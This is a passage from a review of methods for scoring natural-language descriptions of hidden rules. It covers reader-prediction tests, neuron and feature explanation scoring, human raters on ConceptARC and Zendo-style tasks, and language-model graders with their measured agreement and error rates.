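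For each explanation, language models wrote six or ten related questions. Readers judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Chen and colleagues dropped the questions for which the explanation implied no answer and defined two measures on the rest. Precision is the share of questions on which the reader's prediction matches the explained model's answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions, so it is higher when an explanation covers a wider variety of questions.

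On a set of yes-or-no trivia questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. On a task where the model chose the better of two replies, with GPT-4 as the reader, it was about 86% and 92%. These are modest results for questions with two possible answers. The measure does detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made the models justify the answer they had rejected. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with people's ratings of plausibility, so it measures something different from how convincing an explanation sounds.

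Readers often disagreed about what an explanation implied. One model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human, and it included their average lifespans. Some readers thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" because comparing average lifespans would settle that question too. Others thought it did not, because the explanation mentioned neither turtles nor sharks. Agreement between human readers, measured by kappa, was 0.50 on the trivia questions and 0.27 on the replies. GPT-4's judgments agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.30.

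Dropping undecided inputs would be risky when scoring a description of a rule. "It accepts 2, 4, 6" is true of Wason's rule but implies an answer for only that triple, so it would have perfect precision if the other triples were dropped. A marker should count undecided inputs as failures, or at least report how many there were.

### What the reader already knows

A reader who knows the subject may predict a model's outputs well without the description. If a model usually answers trivia questions correctly, a reader who knows the answers can predict most of its replies. Chen and colleagues told readers to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps, but they did not measure how well the readers would have done without the explanation.

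The remedy is a control in which the reader gets everything except the description. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this in two phases. In the first, the reader sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, and predicts the model's next answer. In the second, the reader also sees the explanation. Any improvement in the predictions is due to the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases, with people and language models as readers.

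*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built around this control. It covers 12 topics, including moral dilemmas and power seeking, with 15 templates for each. A template is a short scenario that ends in a yes-or-no question and has five slots, each filled with one of 15 phrases. Each template produces 500 training questions and 50 test questions, and some phrases appear only in the test questions. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so a reader cannot predict the model's reply just by knowing the facts.

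GPT-4, acting as the reader, had to predict how likely a model was to say yes. It saw the model's answers to ten similar training questions, with or without explanations. Mills and colleagues measured the error as KL divergence, a distance between the predicted and actual probabilities that is zero for a perfect prediction. They tested two small models and four kinds of explanation, one of which was the model's own account of its reasoning. Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With the models' own accounts, it was 0.10 for both. The other three kinds didn't reliably reduce the error either. On questions about situational awareness, one model's accounts raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27.

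This could have meant that GPT-4 was bad at using explanations, so Mills and colleagues replaced the model with a simple formula they had written and gave GPT-4 good explanations of it. GPT-4's error was 0.54 with no explanation, 0.30 with a rough account of which phrases pushed the answer towards yes, and 0.16 with the exact weights. GPT-4 could therefore use a helpful explanation, at least for a simple formula. Ten people who made predictions on part of the benchmark also did not clearly benefit overall from any kind of explanation, though some kinds helped them with questions about hiring.

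The models in *ALMANACS* are old, and studies of newer ones disagree about whether explanations help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared readers with and without explanations across seven domains and found that frontier models' explanations of themselves helped. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five readers, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and found that explanations from two Qwen models gave no gain over the transcript alone. This study looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which may be harder to explain. When the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weak readers but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Whether an explanation is measured as helpful or harmful can therefore depend on the reader.

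*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to scientific explanations. It simulates ten settings, including the growth of dugongs, the spread of a disease and people's moral choices about self-driving cars. One model, the "scientist", runs ten experiments and writes an explanation of limited length. GPT-4o, the "novice", then predicts new outcomes from the explanation alone. The score compares the novice's error with the error from always guessing the average outcome. A score of zero means the two errors are equal, and a negative score means the novice's error is smaller.

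The novices generally did worse than the scientists who had run the experiments, so the explanations did not convey everything the scientists had learned. The explanations helped with dugong growth but much less with moral choices. A score below zero does not prove that an explanation helped, because GPT-4o may already know roughly how animals grow. Gandhi and colleagues also tested the scientists before they had run any experiments. When the scientist and the novice are both GPT-4o, that test is close to a control without an explanation.

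A marker can combine these controls when scoring a description. Suppose a reader labels 60% of inputs correctly with no description, 95% with the reference description, and 88% with the candidate description. The candidate adds 28 of the 35 percentage points that the reference adds, or 80%.

Subtracting the control corrects for what the reader already knew, but not for what they can guess from a hint. "It depends on the order of the numbers" doesn't state Wason's rule, yet many readers would guess "increasing" and label almost every triple correctly, so the description would get credit for their guess. Readers who can answer "the description doesn't settle this" are less likely to guess, but the marker has to rely on them to use that option.

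### Predicting when a neuron fires

Some of the largest tests of this kind concern descriptions of neurons, which are units inside a language model. A neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each token of text (a word or part of one). In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 passages marked with a neuron's activations and had it describe what the neuron responds to. Given only this description, a model then predicted the activation for every token in a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and reported that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones.

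A description could score well on this test and still be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4's own assessment ranked highest and checked whether they fired on all the inputs that fitted their descriptions, and on no others. Even these neurons fired on only 64% of the inputs that fitted. As with "never decreasing", testing inputs that fit the candidate description is a good way to find out that it is too broad.

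Predicting a number for every token is slow and expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two simpler tests, for features rather than single neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the model. In detection, the reader decides whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the reader decides whether the marks fit the description. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), 1.5 million features cost about $1,300 this way, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The combined scores correlated at 0.61 with the older test, so they measure something related but not identical.

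These tests usually use balanced sampling. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for example, used 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones, and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups. Random passages are rarely borderline cases, so a description that is somewhat too broad can still score well.

The scores also depend on the feature itself. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people looked for the passage that did not belong with the others, without seeing a description. Across 56 features, their accuracy correlated with the fuzzing score at 0.69 and with the detection score at 0.50. A high score may therefore partly reflect a clear-cut feature that is easy to describe. Comparing several descriptions of the same feature avoids this problem.

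Scores also depend heavily on which inputs happen to be drawn. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent each feature's score was when one part of the test changed. On its scale, 1 means that differences between features fully persist, and values near 0 mean that they are mostly noise. On the token-by-token test, rewording the descriptions gave a consistency of 0.86 for one model and 0.93 for another, but drawing new random examples gave −0.02 and −0.05. Detection scores were only slightly more consistent across new examples, at 0.18 and 0.07. Averages over many features were more stable, so these tests are more reliable for comparing methods than for judging a single description. A marker comparing two descriptions of one rule should at least use the same inputs for both.

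The way researchers build a test sometimes gives the answers away. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2. A rule that ignored the description and only counted the marked tokens reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, while language models that read the description reached 83.8%. The rule worked because passages where the feature was inactive had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 where it was active. The rule needed to know how many marked tokens the inactive passages had, but a version without that information still scored 90.2% on another 500 features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

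The language models were not necessarily using the marks as a clue. When Chen removed the clue and reran one model, its accuracy barely changed. But a score of 84% is weak evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher. Chen recommends reporting each score beside that of the best such rule on the same inputs.

Chen also tested readers on new passages without these clues, using the right descriptions and then shuffled ones. A commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. Both models clearly used the descriptions, but the same descriptions scored about 40% lower with the weaker reader. Scores from this method are therefore comparable only if they come from the same reader and the same inputs.

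## Asking people whether the intended idea was captured

Running programs and testing readers both show which inputs a description accepts. An experimenter may also want to know whether the player found the idea behind the rule. Suppose the rule for a picture puzzle is to remove the top and bottom objects. The rule's author meant objects of any size, shape or colour, including kinds not shown in the examples. No set of test pictures covers them all, and a program would need an exact definition of "object", which the author probably never had. But most people who read "take away the highest thing and the lowest thing" will recognise it as the same idea.

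The best argument for using human raters is that a rule's intended meaning depends on human concepts, and people who share those concepts are well placed to recognise what the author meant. This argument is strongest for tests of humanlike reasoning, because those tests are meant to use human judgement as the standard.

### The ConceptARC study

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used human raters on a large scale in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They worked with ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few demonstrations, each showing a coloured grid before and after a change, then works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

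Beger and colleagues asked three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. The models received the puzzles either as images or as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. The researchers compared them with online participants from an earlier study, who had seen images. That study had collected rules only from participants who got the grid right.

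The raters compared each rule with the puzzle designers' own statement of it and chose one of three classes:

- Correct-intended rules fit the demonstrations and capture the idea the designers had in mind.
- Correct-unintended rules fit the demonstrations but rely on some other pattern.
- Incorrect rules do not fit the demonstrations.

"Correct" is a much weaker standard here than equivalence, because a rule has to fit only a handful of demonstrations and may still fail on the next grid.

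The puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects produced all three classes. The models were working from the text version:

| Solver | Rule, in brief | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A participant | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
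| o3 | Remove every shape that has the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini treated the colour numbers as meaningful, although the designers had intended them as arbitrary labels. Its rule happened to fit the demonstrations but led to a wrong answer on the new grid. Claude's "coloured regions" and the participant's "objects" could refer to different things if an object had two colours, but the raters accepted them as the same idea.

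In another puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. A participant said so directly, and o3 wrote that the answer is the middle element of the list. The raters classed both rules as correct-intended. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values and return the second smallest of them. This gave the right grid, so a marker who looked only at grids would have marked it correct, but the raters classed the rule as correct-unintended. Researchers dispute whether a rule that works for another reason should count as the same rule, and Beger and colleagues stress that they do not regard such rules as incorrect.

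Some of these shortcuts are hard to catch by testing. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule works on all of the puzzle's demonstrations and test grids. Only a new grid with a dense shape at the bottom would expose the problem, and a tester would have to think of making one. A rater can see the problem by reading the rule.

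### What the raters found

When the models worked from text and could run Python code, o3 slightly outscored the participants on grids. The rules behind the correct grids gave a different picture:

| Solver | Grids correct | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
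| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Participants | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct grids. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people.

However, the raters could not classify about 19% of the human rules, because participants had omitted them, had not answered the question or had written too unclearly. Excluding those rules raises the human share of unintended or incorrect rules to about 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's and higher than Claude's 19%. That is unlikely, but people who write unclearly may also have understood less, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller than in the headline figures.

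Participants usually found the intended ideas. Of the 2,456 human rules that the raters could classify, 2,212 were correct-intended, and for 476 of the 480 puzzles at least one participant gave the intended rule. This suggests that other people share the designers' concepts, which supports the argument for human raters.

When given images, the models did much worse on the grids, but they described the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. o3 gave a correct-intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles and a correct grid for 29.2%. The figures were 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude, and 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini. Many of the wrong grids came from misreading the image, for example getting its dimensions wrong. Marking only the grids would have underestimated what the models understood.

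These conclusions assume that the stated rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, and it did in more than 90% of cases for every model, with text and with images. This makes the rules reasonable evidence, though a model could still produce a grid one way and describe a different way of getting the same result.

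Another experiment supports the raters' view that models exploit the numbers that represent colours. Beger and colleagues replaced these digits with symbols such as "?" and "@" in the original ARC puzzles, on which ConceptARC is modelled. The accuracy of the newer GPT-5.2 fell by about 14 percentage points in each of two runs. The model may have been using numerical shortcuts, or it may have done better with digits because they were more familiar from its training.

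### How far the raters agreed

For each rule, one member of the team chose a class and a second member reviewed the choice. When they disagreed or were unsure, the team discussed the rule until it reached a consensus. This procedure catches slips, but a reviewer who knows a colleague's choice may be inclined to agree with it, so the procedure does not show how often two people would make the same choice independently.

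Four raters independently classified 192 rules, one from each model and one from a participant for each of 48 test grids. On average, two raters agreed on 84.8% of the rules and disagreed on about 29. The average kappa was 0.70.

That is good enough for comparing groups of solvers, but one rater's verdict on a single rule is much less reliable. Beger and colleagues also ran each model three times on 48 test grids, and the rules from any two runs received the same class only 66 to 71% of the time. Some of this apparent inconsistency may come from the rating, since raters disagree about 15% of the time over the same rule.

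Psychologists have reported almost identical agreement for much simpler rules. Szollosi, Grigoraș and colleagues (2023), in *How do instructions, examples, and testing shape task representations?*, asked 101 people to discover which arrangements of rocks gave off radiation. The task is one of several modelled on Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of pieces to discover a secret rule. Every rule specified an exact number of rocks of one colour or shape, such as "There is exactly one red rock". Each person wrote a guess for each of three rules, which gave 303 guesses. Two authors marked every guess as correct or incorrect and agreed on 85.48% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. The first author decided the remaining 44.

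Those 44 guesses are 14.5% of the total. The study's main finding was that 44% of guesses were correct with minimal instructions and 74% with the fullest ones. Random marking errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large, but marking that favoured one group could have widened it.

Even with these short rules, a marker who forgets the limit of three rocks could easily misjudge whether two rules are equivalent. An arrangement had one to three rocks, each with one of three shapes and one of three colours, which makes 219 possible arrangements if position doesn't matter. Ten of them fit "exactly three triangles". The same ten fit "at least three triangles", because there is no room for a fourth rock, so the two rules are equivalent. But if the rule is "exactly two triangles", the guess "at least two triangles" is wrong, because those ten arrangements also fit the guess.

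### Turning guesses into a formal language

Szollosi and colleagues also measured how varied the guesses were. The second author grouped the guesses by logical equivalence, counting two as the same if they accepted the same possible arrangements. This produced 35 groups with minimal instructions and 19 with the fullest instructions. Only one person did the grouping, so there is no agreement figure.

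A coder can go further and write each guess as a formula. Bramley, Rothe and colleagues designed an earlier version of the task in *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances*, with coloured cones instead of rocks. They wrote each of their ten rules in words and in lambda calculus, a formal notation for functions that a computer can evaluate. The formula for "All are blue or small" checks whether each cone's colour is blue or its size is small. The 30 participants also wrote down their guesses, but Bramley and colleagues did not analyse the guesses.

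If a coder translated those guesses into the same notation as the reference formula, a computer could check them against it on any number of scenes. Executable translation by hand has the same risks as translation by a model, so two coders would need to translate some guesses independently to show how often they differ. Comparing which scenes the two formulas for a guess accept would be a stricter test than asking whether both coders would mark the guess as correct.

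A formal version would also help researchers compare how complex people's guesses are. *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023) found that 54 children made substantially more complex guesses about hidden rules than 50 adults did. Length alone would be a poor measure of complexity, because a rambling sentence can express a simple rule.

However, some guesses may not fit strict logic. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* found that modelling people's behaviour in a Zendo-style task required assuming that they also consider fuzzy, probabilistic rules. A coder who records "it's usually the red ones" as "all are red" makes the guess more definite than the person who made it intended.

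### What can go wrong with human raters

The most obvious drawback is the time required. Beger and colleagues reviewed 5,760 model answers and at least 2,456 human ones. If two people spent one minute each on every rule, that would take about 270 hours, and the team would have to start again for each new model. They list the difficulty of scaling up as a limitation.

Raters also disagree about borderline cases, especially when the reference has several parts. In *The Illusion of Absence in Magic Tricks*, participants wrote down how they thought magic tricks worked. An author and a student assistant rated the accuracy of each answer on a four-point scale and agreed only 70% of the time. Some tricks depend on several pieces of deception (one rope trick uses three), and the raters had no rule for how many an answer had to mention. The same problem would arise if a card rule had three conditions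 and a player stated only two.

Individual raters can also change their standards. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), one coder labelled what people were doing in their messages to an AI model while playing board games. The coder's threshold for "thinking aloud" shifted partway through, after a pause. When the coder labelled the same 65 messages twice, kappa between the two passes was only 0.40 for that label, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 for the others. A rater who works through thousands of rules could become stricter or more lenient in the same way, which would distort a comparison between models if all of one model's answers were rated first.

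Another problem is that raters often know what the researchers hope to find. The ConceptARC raters belonged to the research team, which included two of the puzzles' designers. This helped them recognise the intended ideas, but it may also have influenced their verdicts on doubtful rules. Beger and colleagues do not mention hiding who had written each rule, and hiding the names would not have been enough, because a rule about a "connected non-zero color component" almost certainly came from a model.

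Raters may also be more forgiving of ordinary human phrasing. A rater who reads "remove the top object" may fill in the missing details without noticing, but search a long, technical rule for errors. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines a related bias in literary criticism, where people and AI models judge style differently depending on whether they believe a human wrote the text. If the ConceptARC raters were more lenient with the human-written rules, the gap between people and models would look larger than it is. Kappa cannot detect this, because four raters who share a bias will agree.

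Beger and colleagues also compared the rules by counting words, which doesn't depend on the raters' verdicts. Human rules were much more likely to include terms such as "object" and "shape", while the models' rules more often included terms like "cell", "row" and "value". This is consistent with the raters' conclusion, but the wording could also differ because the participants saw pictures and the models saw tables of numbers. A better test would be to have someone rewrite a sample of human rules in technical language and a sample of model rules in everyday language, keeping the meaning, and check whether the ratings change.

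### Making ratings more reliable

Several of these problems have known remedies. One is to write the criteria before rating begins. After a poor start, the researchers who studied magic tricks wrote one to four specific criteria for each trick. For a rule-discovery game, the criteria could include the conditions a description must mention and rules for handling ties or missing details.

Raters can also break the judgement into smaller ones. Marking whether a sentence mentions a particular condition is less subjective than deciding whether it captures an idea. In *WatChat* (2024), people, GPT-4 and a specialised program explained why pieces of code behaved in surprising ways. An author and an outside coder read all the explanations and drafted a list of statements that an explanation might make. The two then marked which statements each explanation contained, working in shuffled order and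 without knowing who or what had produced it. Their agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.818.

Shuffling the items and hiding their source make it harder for raters to favour one source, though the wording sometimes gives it away. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026), a benchmark in which models have to apply a hidden rule to an image, also hid the automatic scores and the other raters' judgements. Three raters judged 440 images against fixed written criteria. All three agreed on 95.5% of the images under a strict standard and 88.9% under a looser one. Images are easier to check than sentences, but raters would probably also agree less on descriptions under a looser standard, because it leaves more to their discretion.

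At least one rater should not know the hypothesis. In *Children's Perception of Animacy*, two people coded what children said about moving shapes, and only one of them knew what the study was about. They initially disagreed on 92 of 576 ratings. When they could not settle a disagreement, the coder who did not know the hypothesis decided. This is safer than letting an author decide, as Szollosi and colleagues did.

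A second rater can independently grade just a sample of the answers. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, five experimenters graded free-text answers from people and models. Each graded all the sessions of one test and 20% of the sessions of another, and they discussed any answers that two of them graded differently. Initial agreement was over 95%. This design adds only a fifth to the grading work, but any errors in the other 80% are harder to find.

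Reports should then give enough detail for others to judge the ratings. Without the coding manual, readers can see how well the coders agreed but not which criteria they used. Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, examined 956 articles from four leading psychology journals and found 200 in which people had coded open-ended data. Of these, 79% reported how well the coders agreed, but only 36% provided a coding manual, and only 23% provided one with enough detail.

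Kappa also depends on how much agreement chance alone would produce. The two coders in *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) agreed on 82.5% of texts, slightly less than the markers of the rock guesses, but their kappa was higher, at 0.775. They chose from six categories, so chance would have produced only 22% agreement, compared with about 52% for the rock guesses, which were marked either "correct" or "incorrect".

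Researchers can also inflate kappa, deliberately or not. Conry-Murray and colleagues warn against testing agreement repeatedly until it looks good, and against adding a category for missing data. If two markers agree on 80 of 100 guesses and each marks half of them correct, kappa is 0.60. Adding 50 blank answers, which both markers label "no answer", raises agreement to 130 out of 150 and kappa to 0.80, although the markers are no better at judging descriptions. Researchers who have many blank answers should therefore calculate kappa without them.

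Finally, researchers can check whether disagreements between raters affect their conclusions by repeating the analysis with different sets of ratings. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) does this for strategies that players described in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Two people classified the strategies using fixed criteria. They agreed on 77.3% of them (kappa 0.601), then settled their differences. Players carried out 91.9% of the rules they had announced according to the settled ratings, and 90.8% according to an automatic, rule-based classifier, so the conclusion hardly depends on which ratings are used.

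That classifier matched the settled human labels 87.4% of the time, which suggests that software can take over some of this work. But it sorted messages into a fixed list of familiar strategies, while the ConceptARC raters had to judge whether a new rule captured the idea behind a particular puzzle. Beger and colleagues write that they are "not aware of any objective or algorithmic means" of doing this usefully, and they suggest developing AI systems that could do it reliably.

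## Asking a language model to compare the two texts

A language model can do much of the raters' work. The marker shows it the reference rule and the candidate description and asks whether they mean the same thing. This method needs no program or sample of inputs, and it handles paraphrase well. In the number-triple games of Jhaveri and colleagues, one rule was "mixed signs", and a player wrote that some number must be negative and some other number must not be. The two texts share no words, but the model grader accepted the description, and a human checker agreed.

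A model grader can also handle rules that are hard to program, such as "animal", and it is cheap. Bertolazzi and colleagues spent about $150 on 1,200 category games, including the cost of the models that played them. On simple rules, the grader's verdicts can match a person's almost perfectly. One of the authors checked 200 verdicts on number triples and agreed with 198.

### What the grader is told

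In the game of Jhaveri and colleagues, the player is a language model that announces a rule before each test and gets no feedback on the announcement. With 11 models, three sets of instructions and 80 games for each combination, the study covers 2,640 games, far too many for people to read every announcement. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, does the grading. It receives the announced rule, the reference rule and a few notes on that particular reference rule. Its instructions come to this:

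- Judge the logical meaning and ignore differences in wording.
- Answer no if the rules are of different kinds, for example if one concerns order and the other concerns odd and even numbers.
- Answer no if one rule is broader or narrower than the other.
- Reply with a single word, yes or no.

The grader should therefore answer "yes" only when the two rules are identical, and "no" for the other four relations. A grader that follows these instructions will reject "never decreasing" when the rule is "strictly increasing", even though the two sound similar.

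The notes list statements to accept and near misses to reject. Under the notes for the rule "all even", the grader should accept "each number is even" and reject both "at least one even" and any rule that "uses divisibility instead of parity". The last item was probably meant to catch guesses like "all divisible by 4", but a grader that took it literally would also reject "all divisible by 2", which accepts exactly the same triples as "all even". Anyone who writes such notes should check each line against the reference code.

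Good notes can also give the grader details that the reference sentence leaves out. The code for "mixed signs" accepts any triple with one or two negative numbers, including −5, 0, 0. The description "some numbers are positive and some are negative" is wrong about that triple and 29,699 others, or about one in 270 of the 8 million triples. A grader given only the words "mixed signs" has no reason to reject that description.

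Under one set of instructions, the player announces two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The grader must find the first rule before judging it, and is instructed to keep only the first of two clauses joined by a comma and "and". If a player wrote "all three are even, and the last is the largest", the grader might judge only half of the rule. Having the player put each rule in a separate field is safer, because ordinary code can then extract it.

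### ArticulateRules and the one-in-twenty error rate

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024), an earlier study, used GPT-4 as the grader. It tested whether a model that sorts texts by a rule can also state the rule. Its dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of rule for short strings such as "pig dog 4 cat lizard". The rules range from simple ones, such as "contains a digit", to combinations of conditions, such as "starts with one given word or repeats another, but not both".

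Ordinary examples often don't settle exactly what such a rule covers. If every word is in lower case, nobody can tell whether "contains the word 'dog'" also covers "DOG". Sherburn and colleagues therefore added adversarial inputs, which change a string in ways that test the limits of the rule. They put words in capitals, misspelled them, split them with spaces, or replaced them with synonyms or translations, such as "gato" for "cat". Some inputs were instructions to label the input as true. When models had to learn a rule from examples in the prompt, half of the examples were adversarial.

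Adversarial inputs still don't fully determine which rule a model is using. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model could be using the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where the second word is made up, and nobody would notice unless they tested that word. But the adversarial inputs rule out most of the alternatives a person would think of.

A grader also needs to know the conventions that the rules follow. For example, positions are numbered from zero, so a word "in position 2" is the third word. A grader that counts from one would reject the correct description "the third word is 'fire'" and accept the incorrect description "the second word is 'fire'".

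To test GPT-4 as a grader, Sherburn and colleagues collected 110 descriptions written by a version of GPT-3 that they had trained to explain its rules. They labelled each description by hand as equivalent to the reference rule or not. They drew worked examples from 32 of the descriptions and tested GPT-4 on the other 78. With 16 worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 matched the human label on about 95% of the test descriptions. That is about four errors in 78, which is compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 13%.

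Sherburn and colleagues considered one error in 20 tolerable because they were looking for large effects. If a new training method greatly improved the descriptions, the measured score would still rise clearly. This reasoning holds for their main comparison, in which GPT-4 correctly described 72% of the rules it had learned best and GPT-3 described 7%. They also reviewed by hand 200 of the 480 descriptions used to compare the models.

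The same error rate would be a problem when measuring small effects. When Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 on more varied wordings, its score on one kind of rule rose from 5% to 15%, which they did not count as an improvement. The test had 20 problems, so the rise was from one correct description to three, and a single grading error would have changed the score by five percentage points.

An overall error rate is also a poor guide to the error rate on any particular set of descriptions. A version of GPT-3 trained to apply the rules but not to explain them scored zero on all 200 of its descriptions. If the grader had wrongly accepted one in 20 of these, about ten would have passed, so its errors must have been concentrated on other descriptions, probably ones closer to the correct rule. One near miss in the study was "repeats the word 'bat' and contains the word 'bat'", for a rule that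 required the word at least three times.

### Two audits of number-triple rules

Jhaveri and colleagues checked their grader on a random sample of 200 announcements, half of which it had accepted and half rejected. One of the authors labelled each announcement, and the grader's verdict matched the label in 198 cases (99%). Two errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.6%.

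Even a low error rate can add up over a game, because the player wins if the grader accepts any one of its announcements. Suppose a player makes 20 different wrong announcements, and the grader has an independent 1% chance of accepting each. The player would win 18% of the games it should have lost (1 − 0.99^20). The real figure may be lower, since many players repeat the same guess and this grader always gives the same verdict for the same text.

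The second audit concerns a different model, which combines two methods from earlier sections. Jhaveri and colleagues wanted to know whether players chose triples that fitted their current guess. They had a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, translate each guess into Python, then ran the program on the triple the player had chosen. The result matched the author's label in 197 of 200 cases (98.5%).

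The author checked only the answer for one triple, so the 98.5% doesn't measure how many translations were correct. If the guess is "strictly decreasing" and the program wrongly allows ties, it will still give the right answer for 9, 6, 3 and every other triple without a tie. The audit supports using the programs to classify individual tests. To show that they could replace the text grader, someone would have to compare them with correct programs over the whole domain.

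Such a comparison would have been feasible because Jhaveri and colleagues had already written all the reference rules as code and run them on all 8 million triples to choose starting examples. They could have run the translated announcements on the same triples and compared the results with the text grader's verdicts. A person could then have read only the announcements on which the two methods disagreed, though this would have missed errors that both methods made.

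The grading was equally accurate in a second game, the Blicket test, which psychologists developed to study how children learn about causes. A device switches on depending on which objects are placed on it, and the player must name the objects that matter and state the rule. The rule may require all of those objects, at least one, or exactly one. The author's labels matched 199 of 200 verdicts on announcements and 197 of 200 on individual tests.

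Two features make these announcements easy to grade. The player must list the relevant objects in a fixed format, so half of the comparison is matching two lists. The prompt also covers specific near misses. For example, if three objects matter, the grader must not accept "an odd number of them" for "exactly one". These descriptions are equivalent when two objects matter, but with three they differ only when all three are on the device, a case a quick reader could easily overlook.

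### Twelve models as judges of word categories

In the category games of Bertolazzi and colleagues, each model plays the game and, in separate calls, acts as the "oracle" that judges the player's moves. The oracle checks whether three proposed items all belong to the hidden category, and whether a guess names the right category. For guesses, the prompt gives the oracle the two texts and asks whether they are "semantically equivalent (same meaning, possibly different wording)". It includes no notes on the category and no worked examples.

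A human annotator checked one set of items and one guess from each game, using search engines and WordNet, the database of word meanings from which the categories came. Most oracles matched the annotator in 85 to 95% of cases, but kappa ranged from 0.34 for Mistral-Small-24B on guesses to 0.98 for GPT-5.2-Chat on both kinds of judgement.

A model can also be better at one kind of judgement than the other. MiniMax-M2.5 had kappas of 0.67 and 0.91 on the two. So a model that sorts items reliably may not compare descriptions reliably, and vice versa.

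Each model judged its own games, so the success rates do not share a common standard. If a lenient oracle accepts a wrong guess, the game ends with a win. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested whether oracle errors affected success and found no clear effect. They estimated a 12% reduction in the odds of winning, but the data were compatible with anything from a 34% reduction to an 18% increase. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the annotator checked only one guess per game and the analysis used the oracle's own verdict to define success. Using one strong grader for every player, as Jhaveri and colleagues did, would at least hold them all to the same standard.

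Bertolazzi and colleagues also used a model for a finer judgement. After the games, GPT-5-Mini labelled how each working guess related to the hidden category, choosing from the five relations in Klayman and Ha's scheme. The prompt defined each relation and gave an example of each for the category "animal":

| Guess | Relation to "animal" |
|---|---|
| animal | identical |
| mammal | narrower |
| living thing | broader |
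| carnivore | partly overlapping |
| mineral | disjoint |

The fourth example is debatable. "Carnivore" extends beyond "animal" only if it includes plants such as the Venus flytrap. If it means a meat-eating animal, as it usually does, it is narrower than "animal". A model that learns from this example could label other narrow guesses as overlapping, which could affect the study's finding that overlapping guesses were more common in failed games. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not report that anyone checked these labels.

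The five labels are still more useful than a yes or no, because they show how a guess is wrong. They also make it easy to check the oracle. Any guess that the oracle accepts should get the label "identical", and a person could review the exceptions.

### Why some graders did better than others

The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Rules | Grader | Help for the grader | Human check | Matching verdicts |
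|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherburn and colleagues | 29 kinds of text rule | GPT-4 | 16 worked examples | 78 hand-labelled pairs | about 95% |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | 16 number rules | Llama-3.3-70B | Notes on each rule | One author, 200 verdicts | 99% |
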